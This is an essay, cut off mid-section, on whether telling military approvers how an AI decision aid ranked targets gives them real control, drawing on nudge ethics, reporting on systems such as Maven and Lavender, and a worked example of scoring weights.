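# Does telling approvers how an AI ranked targets give them back control of the choice?

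## How a ranked target list reaches its approver, and what can be disclosed about it

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, in what order and with which weapons. Staff officers and intelligence analysts long did most of this work by hand, collecting reports and drawing up lists of possible targets for a commander. Armed forces now give much of it to decision aids, software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options for a person who decides. The person with authority to accept or refuse a recommended target is the approver, and officials who defend the software tend to cite the approver's role. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*.

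The approver decides on a list that software has already put together. The software leaves some candidates out and ranks the rest. People tend to favour options that come first or that someone has preselected for them, so the layout of the list can shape an approval that looks free. A common remedy is disclosure, which can mean telling the approver about the ranking logic (the criteria, weights, thresholds and data that determine each option's score and position), telling her how order influences people's choices, or both.

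Views differ on whether disclosure gives an approver back control of the choice. On one view, an approver who knows how the list was produced and approves a target anyway has made the choice her own. On another, knowing about an influence does not give her the power to resist it, so disclosure may not weaken the list's influence on her. On a third, she has control only if she can set or change the ranking herself. Judging between these views requires knowing how such a list is produced, what can be disclosed about it, and what would make an approval the approver's own.

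### From data to an ordered list

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, dates decision aids to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers wrote the rules for those systems by hand, whereas machine learning systems derive patterns from large volumes of data. This can make disclosure harder, because an officer can read a hand-written rule aloud to an approver, but a trained model may contain nothing as easy to read.

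The steps are much the same across systems. Software takes in satellite pictures, drone video or intercepted calls, and models pick out objects or people. The system then scores and ranks these candidates, and a person approves or rejects them. Wood and colleagues describe the Israeli system Lavender, which the public knows mainly through reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. By these accounts, Lavender uses patterns of phone calls, messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence to give each person a risk score. It then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

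A threshold often determines which of the people scored go on the list. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, illustrates this with a fictional story written as a warning. An army rates residents from 1 to 10 for the likelihood that they belong to the opposing force, and its software classifies anyone rated seven or higher as a member. A man called Christo scores seven, and an analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence and confirm or reject the rating. With a cut-off of eight, the software would not have classified Christo as a member, so the choice of threshold partly determined the outcome before the analyst opened the file.

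A prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and the user sees a yellow box around each. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all in the same interface. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

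The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, by the White House's count. Central Command describes a modest role for AI. A spokesman told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI supports the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts can focus on higher-level analysis and verification.

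Public accounts differ on whether Maven ranks targets. The Washington Post, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Maven, then running with Anthropic's language model Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relayed the claim. Klare likewise writes, without giving a source, that commanders can generate lists by criteria such as radar station or missile battery and rank them by strategic importance. CSIS documents a different kind of ranking, in which an algorithm proposes and ranks the assets that could carry out a given strike. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude does not directly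 recommend targets but helps synchronise Maven's other modules.

These accounts are compatible if Maven ranks targets and Claude serves as its interface. The evidence that Maven ranked targets for the Iran campaign comes largely from two unnamed people, and none of the accounts gives the criteria or weights behind the ranking.

There is no one obvious moment of approval. Defense One, following the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes six steps in the planning process. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, a planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues orders to units. A ranking could enter at several of these points, and the person who gives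 final approval may know only the end product. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, notes that the system can also restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or clearance. Two people in the same chain may therefore see different information, and telling one of them about the ranking does not inform the other.

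### Four candidates and two sets of weights

The real weights are not public, so this example is invented. A decision aid scores four candidate targets from 0 to 10 on military value, confidence (how sure the analysts are that they have identified the target correctly) and urgency. It multiplies these scores by weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively and adds the results. Candidate A scores 9, 4 and 6, so its total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.9.

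| Candidate | Value | Confidence | Urgency | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 (1st) | 6.4 (3rd) |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.7 (2nd) | 7.0 (1st) |
| C | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.1 (4th) | 6.0 (4th) |
| D | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.2 (3rd) | 6.6 (2nd) |

The two right-hand columns use the same evidence and differ only in that a tenth of the total weight has moved from value to confidence, which drops A from first place to third. Each candidate's score changes by 0.1 times its confidence score minus its value score, so A loses 0.5, B gains 0.3 and D gains 0.4. A shift of only 0.025, to weights of 0.475 for value and 0.325 for confidence, ties A and B at 6.775, and anything beyond that puts B first. Few commanders could say why value should count for 0.5 rather than 0.47, though the lower weight would put B ahead of A.

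Adding a threshold of 6.5 means the approver sees only candidates that score above it. She sees A and B with the original weights, but B and D with the altered ones. In the second case she has not refused A, because she was never shown it. An essay in War on the Rocks on AI and the oversight of targeting calls this the "triage trap", in which the workflow settles which options a commander ever sees.

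The designer also chooses how to combine the scores. Adding weighted scores lets a high value score make up for a low confidence score, which is how target A heads the list even though analysts rate it only 4 out of 10 for confidence. If the designer instead required a confidence score of at least 5, A would drop out whatever the weights. The choice between these rules depends on how much doubt is tolerable before a strike, and an approver who sees only "A, 6.9" cannot tell that the designer has already made that judgment.

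The scores are also only as good as the records behind them. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Defense One puts the dead at 175, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and Klare cites officials who thought human error more likely. But an outdated record would cause the same kind of mistake in a scoring system. If B's confidence score of 9 rested on one, B would still lead the altered list, and an approver who knew all three weights could not detect the error from them. To catch such mistakes, disclosure has to cover the data as well as the ranking logic.

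### Nudges, defaults and order effects

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or changing incentives much. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) includes two stock examples. A cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and more diners pick it. A driving-licence form registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box to opt out, and more of them end up registered. The second example uses a default, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. An order effect is a shift in choice caused by an option's place in a sequence.

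By these definitions, ranking A first can be a nudge, because the approver can still pick B, C or D and neither gains nor loses by doing so. The ranking becomes a default if the top target goes forward unless the approver objects in time, but not if nothing happens until someone approves. A threshold that hides A is stronger than a nudge because it removes an option.

Order-dependence is how much a target's approval rate changes with its place in the list when the evidence stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 approvers accept target A when it is listed first and 50 of 100 accept it when it is listed third. The order-dependence is 20 percentage points. The retained share is the size of this effect with disclosure divided by its size without disclosure. If warning approvers that people tend to favor the first target cuts the gap to 15 points, the retained share is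 15/20, or 0.75. A retained share near 1 means that disclosure barely changed the effect, and one near 0 means that it removed almost all of it.

### What there is to tell an approver

"Be transparent about the ranking" is a vague instruction, but De Marco and Douglas's distinction between environmental facts, effect facts and nudger facts about a nudge makes it precise. In a cafeteria, for example, an environmental fact is that the healthy food is at eye level. An effect fact is that this placement may influence what people choose. The nudger fact is that someone arranged the placement, knowing its effect, in order to influence them.

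For the four candidates, the environmental fact is that A is first on a list ordered from highest score to lowest. The effect fact is that being first makes a candidate more likely to be approved, whichever candidate it is. The nudger fact, if there is one, is that somebody put A first knowing this and wanting approvers to accept A.

The weights do not fit neatly into this scheme, because food on a shelf has no score. They are closest to environmental facts, since they explain how the environment came to be as it is, and they are certainly not effect facts. An approver who learns that value counts for 0.5, confidence for 0.3 and urgency for 0.2 can recompute every total and see exactly why A leads. This helps her question the ranking, but she has learned nothing about how A's lead affects her, so she has no new reason to question her own reaction to it. Much of what passes for transparency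 in decision aids is of this kind, since engineers naturally provide a breakdown of the score.

The nudger fact may be false. A programmer who sorts a list by score may be following convention, without meaning to steer anybody. First place still draws approvals, but there is no intention to disclose. If the approver asked who arranged the list and why, she would get a truthful and reassuring answer that did not help her notice the effect. The answer would alarm her if, for instance, a headquarters had raised the weight on value because approvers were turning down too many high-value targets. De Marco and Douglas work from typical examples of nudges and offer no strict definition, so their scheme does not settle whether the programmer's list counts as one. It does count on the definition given above, which requires a predictable shift in choices, whatever the motive.

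Disclosure can also be more or less general. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom De Marco and Douglas discuss, ask governments to inform people of efforts to exploit their decision-making foibles, and quite general information would seem to satisfy them. Luc Bovens asks for more, that a watchful person be able to recognise each particular interference. A training slide warning that people favour the top of a list would partly meet Hausman and Welch's demand. Meeting Bovens's would take something at the point of choice, such as a note that A's position on this list may be influencing this approval.

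De Marco and Douglas find four views in the literature on what counts as being transparent about these facts.

Hypothetical disclosure requires only that those who nudge be able or willing to defend the policy openly. This is close to the publicity principle, which says a steer is legitimate only if those who use it could, or do, defend it openly to the people it steers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge", take the principle from John Rawls. A military command that could justify the weights in its target ranking if asked would meet the standard of hypothetical disclosure without telling the approver anything.

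Actual disclosure requires someone to give out the facts, and it matters a great deal who receives them. A command might explain its ranking logic to a legislature, an inspector or its own lawyers but not to the officer at the screen. That could serve accountability well enough, but De Marco and Douglas point out that disclosure to other people has little or no bearing on what the person being influenced is aware of.

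Under the hypothetical awareness definition, a nudge is transparent if the chooser can easily learn the relevant facts, whether or not she does. A screen makes the ranking logic transparent in this sense if she can click on a target's overall score, such as 6.9, to see the three scores and weights behind it. To make the influence of list order transparent too, the screen might let her reshuffle the list and see how her preference changes.

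Actual awareness requires the approver to know the facts when she chooses, whether or not anyone told her. De Marco and Douglas imagine Sunstein walking into the cafeteria, where he could easily spot the arrangement without a notice. An approver with a background in the psychology of choice might likewise recognize how a ranked list influences her without being told. A colleague who had clicked past a warning about it many times might still be unaware of that influence when choosing.

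Whether a ranking is transparent therefore depends on which facts are meant and which standard is applied. The usual score breakdown gives approvers actual disclosure of the ranking logic but no disclosure of how the list's order influences them. De Marco and Douglas drew these distinctions in arguing that a person can easily resist a nudge she is unaware of, which bears on whether awareness is the right aim.

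### Three tests of authorship

Whether disclosure returns the decision to the approver depends on what makes a decision someone's own. Philosophers give quite different accounts of this, and three of them yield usable tests.

The test of dependence is whether the approver's choice would change if only the order of the targets did. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), that a person has the control that responsibility requires when the mechanism behind her action is her own and responds to reasons. A target's position on a screen is not by itself a reason to destroy a building, so to the extent that the approver's choice follows position, she is not responding to reasons. Wood and colleagues similarly warn that the framing of recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when a human formally makes the whole decision.

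Depending on rank can be reasonable, because rank can carry information. If a commander has deliberately raised the weight on confidence, the approver can learn something about the commander's priorities from A's fall to third place, and she may be right to take it into account. The test detects only the influence that position has beyond the information it conveys. A clean check would keep the scores and weights fixed, shuffle the order and see whether approvals change. Even then, it would show only how a group of approvers behaves, because one officer can't decide the same case for the first time twice.

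An approver's choice passes the test of endorsement if she would stand by it on learning how it arose. The test comes from John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired her capacity for it. Christman was writing about desires that people form over time, so applying his account to a single approval made in minutes stretches it. The test is also slightly more demanding than his, since standing by a choice takes more than not resisting it. Both his account and the test depend on how a desire or choice arose. Two approvers may choose the same target for the same stated reasons, and only one of them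 may be content when she learns how the target reached her.

An approver passes the test of answerability if she can give reasons for the target other than its rank. Angela Smith, in *Responsibility as Answerability* (2015), holds that to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it. The test goes further by requiring that the approver be able to meet such a demand. She could meet it by saying "It is a working command post, and we have two independent sources for that," but not by saying "It was at the top."

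One approval can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an officer sees the original list and approves A. Asked why, she cites its military value and the signals intercepted there that morning, both true and both in the file, so she is answerable. But she would have passed over A if it had been listed third with the same file, so she fails on dependence. Whether she passes on endorsement depends on how she reacts to learning that A's first place made the difference. She may say that some target had to come first and the case was sound, or she may be appalled that the layout of a screen decided whether people lived.

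A second officer approves every target that reaches him, so shuffling the list doesn't change his decisions. But the only reason he could give for approving target B is that it was on the list. An experiment that looked only for order effects would miss this dependence.

A third officer approves D after studying the file. She would have approved it wherever it appeared on the list, and she can defend her decision. Later she learns that the threshold had excluded A from the list she saw, and that D's urgency score of 9 came from a unit under orders to find more targets. Her approval passes the tests of dependence and answerability but fails the test of endorsement, because she would not have signed had she known these facts. Disclosing the weights or warning her about the influence of first place would not have revealed either one.

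## The case that disclosure makes the choice the approver's own

Writers who defend nudges and writers who attack them often agree that the main danger is concealment. Their view suggests that if an approver is told how the software ordered the targets and how a list's order affects people, and is free to refuse, then whatever she approves is her own decision. But these writers were discussing cafeterias, pension plans and organ donation, where most people choose for themselves. An approver chooses on behalf of an army, and other people bear the consequences.

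### The publicity principle and its stricter versions

The view comes from a test that Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the rule the agent acts on) is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical. It depends on what an ideal and rational public would accept, so an official can pass it without publishing anything. The test is also purely negative, meaning it can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right.

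John Rawls revived the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where publicity is one of the formal conditions on any conception of right. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, describes the general thought that moral rules must be suitable to be widely known, taught, and used to justify one's behaviour to others. Rawls traced the idea back through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant.

Thaler and Sunstein applied the publicity principle to government in *Nudge* (2008). They gave two reasons, which Hansen and Jespersen set out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013). The first is prudence, since a government faces embarrassment or worse if an indefensible policy comes to light. The second is respect. A government that could not defend its policies openly treats citizens as tools for its own manipulation, and Thaler and Sunstein connect this with the prohibition on lying.

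The argument from respect also applies to targeting. A headquarters that wants officers to prefer high-value targets is entitled to order them to. If it instead quietly raises the weight on value in the AI's ranking, it gets the approvals it wants, while the officers' signatures make it look as if they weighed each case themselves.

De Marco and Douglas report that Hausman and Welch want governments to actually inform people, even when this makes a nudge less effective. The worry behind this demand, which Gingerich (2015) quotes, is that nudges may threaten a person's "control over her own choosing". Hausman and Welch think nudges are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion to the extent that they attempt to undermine her control over her own deliberation. A person can therefore lose some control over her choice even when she keeps every option.

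Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, reached his version by considering a government that fights obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Thaler and Sunstein object to such images even if the government announces them in advance, because nobody could see or monitor them. Bovens concluded that announcing a type of influence is not enough, so he asks that people be able to recognise each use of it. A diner can notice that the fruit comes first in the line, but no viewer can notice a spliced frame, and a government allowed to use such frames could slip in advertisements for itself before an election.

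He asked only that a watchful person be able in principle to spot the arrangement and expose it, not that there be a notice beside the food. This protects minorities who voted against being steered, since any of them can choose to become watchful.

A ranked target list partly passes Bovens's test. The approver can see that A is first, and if she knows anything about order effects, she can recognise their influence on this occasion. But however watchful she is, she can't recognise the threshold or the weights unless the screen displays them. When hidden, they are more like a frame spliced into a film than fruit placed prominently in a cafeteria.

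### The argument in steps

The strongest version of the view combines the demand that headquarters actually inform the approver with the demand that she can recognise each use of the influence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Hidden influence wrongs the chooser, because it takes some control of her deliberation without her knowledge.
2. Disclosure ends the hiding.
3. Someone who knows of an influence, remains free to refuse and still goes along with it has made the choice her own.

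Bovens gives the best support for the claim about hidden influence, and his reasoning applies directly to lists. He writes that when the order of items influences his choice, he seems to be following a rule he cannot identify with. An item's being first can cause him to choose it but doesn't make it more desirable than later ones, so he isn't fully in control.

Bovens's example of what disclosure can do is a car radio. People readily add an expensive radio to a new car on the day they buy it, but would not pay the same price for it the next day. Once someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. Some decline the radio when they buy the car, while others may conclude that they should be willing to buy it a day later. Bovens could not say which they would do.

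An approver who learns that she tends to accept whichever targets come first could become stricter about top-ranked targets or more lenient about lower ones, and the second correction would mean more strikes. Disclosure gives her a reason to treat similar cases alike but leaves open which cases justify an attack. On this view, she should be the one to decide where to draw that line.

For disclosure to stop the influence on the approver from being hidden, it has to cover both how the AI ranked the targets and how the order of the list can sway the choice. The approver also has to understand the disclosure, which a notice alone does not ensure. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and found that in several of them only about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about what they had been told.

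Two arguments support the claim that a knowing choice is the chooser's own. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) answered critics by arguing that nudges leave human agency fully intact because they do not compromise freedom of choice, and that people always exercise agency within some arrangement of options. Any list of targets has to put one first, whoever draws it up, so an approver can never choose without an order. On this reasoning, an order she knows about is the best she can get.

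Sunstein's argument, however, proves more than the disclosure view needs. If freedom to refuse were enough to make the choice the approver's own, it would be hers before anyone told her how the AI ranked the targets. Disclosure can make a difference only if ownership requires something more. The test of endorsement adds that she would stand by her choice on learning what influenced it. While the influence stays hidden, anyone can only guess whether she would. With disclosure, she knows about the influence before she decides, so if she goes ahead, she has answered that question herself.

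Hansen and Jespersen argue that policymakers use nudges precisely where people fail to act on their considered preferences, so policymakers cannot assume that the same people will easily choose otherwise, even if they are free to in principle. They add that nudges of this sort change behaviour at least without people's active consent and knowledge. Disclosure can give people the knowledge, and perhaps make consent possible, but the case for it depends heavily on the assumption that an informed person is able to act on what she knows.

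People seem to think that conscious influence leaves more room for authorship. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, asked respondents about programmes meant to improve decisions. Those who saw a programme's influence as more conscious than subconscious said that their decisions under it would be more "authentic". This is weak evidence that disclosure restores authorship, because the respondents were predicting how they would feel. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) describes a study in which people who imagined a nudge expected it to harm their autonomy, but others who encountered the same nudge reported no loss. People seem to feel that a choice is their own even when they have been steered, so that feeling cannot show that disclosure gave them back ownership.

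### Consent, information or trickery

In most experiments, chiefly on defaults, people told about a nudge have usually followed it about as often as people who were not told. Bovens thought that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". If that were generally true, disclosure would stop them from working, and the choice would then be free of them. The experiments therefore seem to count against the view that disclosure frees the chooser, though its defenders have a reply.

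They can say that trickery depends on the victim's ignorance, just as a conjuror's audience stops being fooled once it has seen the hidden compartment. If an influence persists after disclosure, it was not working by trickery. People must be following it because they accept it or find it informative, and in either case the choice is theirs. On this reading, a retained share near 1 is reassuring because it means that people shown the steer were content to follow it.

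Some evidence supports the informational part of the reply. De Ridder and colleagues note that people may read a default as an implicit recommendation from an expert. In experiments with an imaginary university that had preselected students' courses, the preselection was more effective when students learned that the administration had made it. Similarly, Bovens describes a government that sets a default pension plan for people who know little about pensions, much as a doctor recommends a treatment. The default supplies expertise that the chooser lacks, and telling her about it removes nothing of value.

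Bovens sees little to object to when someone consents to being steered by arranging her own fridge, picking a partner who will nudge her, or joining a company that openly steers its staff towards healthy food. An officer could similarly consent to a ranking by asking for one. More often, the software is already running when she arrives at her post, and she has consented only in the sense that she hasn't complained.

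If an influence persists after disclosure, it also doesn't follow that the person consents to it. Influences can bypass judgment when people are unaware of them, but there may be other ways. A visual illusion persists after someone has measured the lines, but that doesn't mean they agree with it. People may also not have taken in the notice, as Michaelsen's figures on comprehension suggest, in which case they were never informed. A high retained share could reflect consent, useful information, an unread notice or an inability to resist.

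An experiment could separate some of these explanations by showing approvers the four candidates in random order and telling them the order is random. First place would then carry no information about the targets, so approvers who still favoured whichever target came first couldn't be using the order as advice. They might conceivably have agreed to let chance decide, but an officer who gave that reason for a strike would fail the test of answerability. The remaining explanation would be the effect of position itself. An ordinary ranked list makes that effect hard to separate from the use of the order as advice, because the top target usually does have the highest score.

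### What preferences can and cannot protect

Defenders can also cite evidence that nudges were never very powerful. De Ridder and colleagues reviewed studies of "nudgeability", meaning how susceptible people are to nudges, and concluded that "people cannot be nudged into something they do not want". A default that paid part of people's tax refunds into savings had no effect on those who had already planned to spend the money. Moving wholemeal bread to a more convenient shelf failed too, presumably because shoppers bought their usual bread. In another experiment, thirst and concern for health drove people's choice of soft drink size whether or not a nudge was present.

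The authors propose that nudgeability follows an inverted U, peaking among people who are indifferent or torn. People firmly opposed to an option ignore the nudge, and people who already want it don't need one. Few studies have tested this directly, so the authors offer the curve as a hypothesis for future research.

An approver choosing between two unfamiliar targets is probably near the top of that curve. Her strong preferences about kinds of target protect against the worst errors. She would refuse a hospital at the head of the list, for example. But if A and B both look lawful and useful, those preferences rule out neither, and she had no preference between these two places before she opened the file.

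In the worked example, target A scores much higher on value and target B on confidence. An officer who cares about both will feel ambivalent, and the research links ambivalence to greater nudgeability. The two totals are close enough that a slight nudge could decide her choice. A ranking therefore has most influence where the approver's preferences protect her least from it, which is also where its designers' choice of weights matters most.

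"Preference" may not be the right word for what the approver needs, because she can be mistaken about whether a building is a command post, while someone who chooses white bread over wholemeal cannot be mistaken about what she likes. The nearest equivalent of a prior preference is a prior assessment. An analyst who has followed a unit for months may hold one firmly enough to resist the list's influence, but an officer reviewing names for the first time has none. Applying the studies to approvers is an extrapolation, since most of them dealt with simple and uncontroversial behaviour such as eating well or cutting plastic waste, and de Ridder and colleagues call for research on harder cases.

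Their review also found that having more time to choose did not by itself weaken default effects. Stating one's preferences beforehand did seem to weaken them, and listing the merits of the option that was not preselected could eliminate them. An approver might write down what would justify a strike before she sees the ranking, or make the case for B before approving A. Either step would give her something to weigh against the list's order, which a notice about order effects does not.

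### What military policy asks people to understand

Defence ministries have adopted a version of the disclosure view by treating understanding a system as part of controlling it. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, traceability, calls for "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it is operated, and for auditable methods and data sources. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO's 2021 principles and the British defence policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) have comparable clauses.

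| Text | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US principle of traceability | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, how it was developed and how it operates |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Trained operators" | The interface of the weapon system |
| NATO principle of explainability and traceability | Not specified | AI applications, which must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
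| British principle of understanding | "Relevant individuals" | AI-enabled systems and their outputs |

None of these clauses expressly requires disclosing a ranking's criteria and weights to the person who approves a target. The US principle comes close, since a decision aid's methods would naturally include how it scores. The British wording comes closer in another respect, because a ranked list is an output and somebody must understand it. Directive 3000.09 is the most specific about the operator, but it governs weapon systems, and software that only recommends targets to a staff may fall outside it.

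None of them mentions how the order of the targets affects the approver's choice. They require an understanding only of the machine, so a headquarters could comply in full without ever warning an officer that a target is more likely to be chosen if it is listed first.

The quoted wording dates from 2020 to 2023, and defence ministries revise such texts. The comparison therefore shows what each body thought people needed to understand when it published its principles, not which clauses bind a headquarters in late 2026. The underlying question was still open on 16 September 2026, when witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

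### A defensible policy and an uninformed approver

"Relevant personnel" might mean the approver, but it might equally mean the system's engineers or auditors. A command can also meet the publicity principle without telling the approver anything.

Military secrecy makes this a practical possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a state that plans a police operation against a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, but that hardly makes it unjust. Likewise, an enemy who knew the weights in a target ranking could rearrange its forces to score lower. A government can reasonably keep the weights secret and publicly defend only the general policy of using a classified ranking. This would satisfy the publicity principle at that general level but leave the approver no better informed than the public.

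A defender of disclosure has to reply that the approver herself must know that she is being steered, as Hausman and Welch's demand implies. The reply is sound, but it changes the role of the publicity principle. Public defence serves the relation between those who steer and those they steer. Schmidt (2017) argues in *The Power to Nudge* that suitably transparent and democratically controlled nudging avoids "alien control", in which some people can impose their will on others. That gives a legislature reason to examine how an army ranks its targets, but whether a particular approval is the approver's own depends on what she knew when she gave it.

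Bovens's requirement comes closer, because it concerns what a person can recognise when choosing. In public life, it works partly because many people face the same influence. If one of a cafeteria's thousands of diners notices how the food is arranged and complains, the rest benefit. A classified target list may have only a handful of readers, most of whom have no reason to look for an influence on someone else's judgment. The approver may be the only person able to notice that the order of the list is swaying her, and she has to notice it while she is deciding.

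## The case that knowing about an influence does not give the power to resist it

Noticing an influence and resisting it are separate abilities, and a person can have either without the other. A smoker may know exactly why she reaches for a cigarette and still reach for it. A man who dislikes sweets can walk past a shop's display without noticing that someone arranged it to tempt him. On this view, telling an approver how the AI ranked the targets only enables her to notice the ranking's influence. It doesn't enable her to set the ranking aside, so her approvals may follow the list as closely as before.

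### Whether resistance needs awareness

Many writers on nudging assume that the two abilities go together. De Marco and Douglas reconstruct their reasoning in three premises:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.

If all three are true, a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. Most writers soften the premise about permissibility, saying that being hard to resist counts heavily against a nudge but doesn't rule it out. They tend to leave the premise about awareness unqualified. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby finds it "hard to see how someone could easily avoid something they are unaware of".

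The philosopher Yashar Saghai developed the idea most fully. In his account, a person can easily resist a nudge if she can notice the pressure, can inhibit the inclination it triggers, and is not in circumstances that make either much harder.

De Marco and Douglas think the premise about awareness is false. In one of their cases, Giovanni runs a company and wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he secretly has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob, an employee, has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for the healthier option and takes it. He easily resists the nudge, though he doesn't know about it and has no easy way to find out.

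Jacob's colleague Liliana is on a diet, and the unhealthy food tempts her, partly because of where it is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and how one exception leads to another, and she leaves the food behind. Her case answers the possible objection that Jacob had nothing to resist because the snacks never tempted him. In another version, she imagines the chocolate pudding as mud and the temptation fades, so she resists the nudge even if resisting requires undoing its effect on her desires. In both versions, she knows that she is tempted but not that someone is steering her.

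A harder objection is that a person resists a nudge only if she means to act against it. De Marco and Douglas illustrate this with Lois Lane, who plans to meet Clark Kent and so meets Superman without intending to. Liliana likewise goes against the nudge by choosing the salad, but doesn't intend to defy it. They accept that deliberate defiance takes awareness, but deny that it is the only kind of resistance. A well-meaning employer might put the healthy food at eye level, with only a tiny effect on a diner's motivation. After normal deliberation, she picks the unhealthy dish she would have picked anyway. If resistance had to be deliberate, this nudge would be objectionable merely because she could not detect it, which they find hard to believe. They conclude that anyone who intentionally does something contrary to what the nudger wants has resisted the nudge, even if she didn't mean to defy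 it.

The argument refutes the premise, and an approver can be in Jacob's position. An officer who never approves a target with a confidence score below 5 will turn down target A in the worked example, even if it is at the top of the list and she has never heard of order effects. But Jacob and Liliana both had a settled goal before they reached the counter. The officer's rule doesn't protect her in this way when she compares B with D, because both pass it.

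### Whether awareness is enough

Unlike Jacob, an approver who has received a disclosure knows about the influence, and the question is whether she can resist it. De Marco and Douglas show that awareness is unnecessary for resistance, but they leave open whether it is sufficient.

They come closest when they consider the weaker claim that transparency tends to make nudges easier to resist. They hesitate to accept it because disclosure has often left a nudge's effect intact in experiments, and because an openly explained default can look like a recommendation and so become harder to refuse. They consider these reasons weak, and expect the answer to vary from one nudge to another.

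Saghai treats noticing an influence and inhibiting the inclination it produces as separate capacities, which gives a better reason to think that awareness isn't enough for resistance. De Marco and Douglas reject only the requirement to notice. Without that requirement, easy resistance depends on whether the person can inhibit the inclination and whether her circumstances allow her to. Telling an approver about order effects doesn't strengthen her self-control or give her more time.

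Knowing about an influence may not even show an approver what to resist. Liliana can feel her appetite for the pudding and push against it, but an approver who reads A's file first may just find it more persuasive. In the earlier invented example, 70 approvers in 100 accept target A when it is listed first and 50 accept it when it is listed third. If listing A first never puts anyone off, 50 of the 70 would have accepted it anyway and 20 accepted it because of its place. None of the 70 could tell from these figures which group she is in. If they all refused A to be safe, they would discard 50 approvals that did not depend on its place, and if they all kept their approvals, the 20 that did would remain.

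Disclosure might even make things worse. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, discuss an example from the philosophers Christian Coons and Michael Weber, in which someone learns that she is about to be forcibly injected with love potion. The warning does not make the injection permissible, and she is now aware of losing her agency. Ivanković and Engelen reply that governments have strong reasons to avoid techniques people cannot resist even after disclosure, though they admit that it will often be hard to tell which techniques those are. A headquarters cannot simply stop ordering its targets, and if it shuffled them, it would lose whatever benefit the ranking provided.

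### What watchfulness would demand of an approver

Ivanković and Engelen think people can learn to handle nudges through what they call watchfulness. Bovens had relied on the idea of a watchful person without explaining what she can do. They describe watchfulness as a capacity, supported by outside resources, to detect hidden nudges that work against one's aims. A watchful person is neither oblivious to influences nor constantly aware of all of them.

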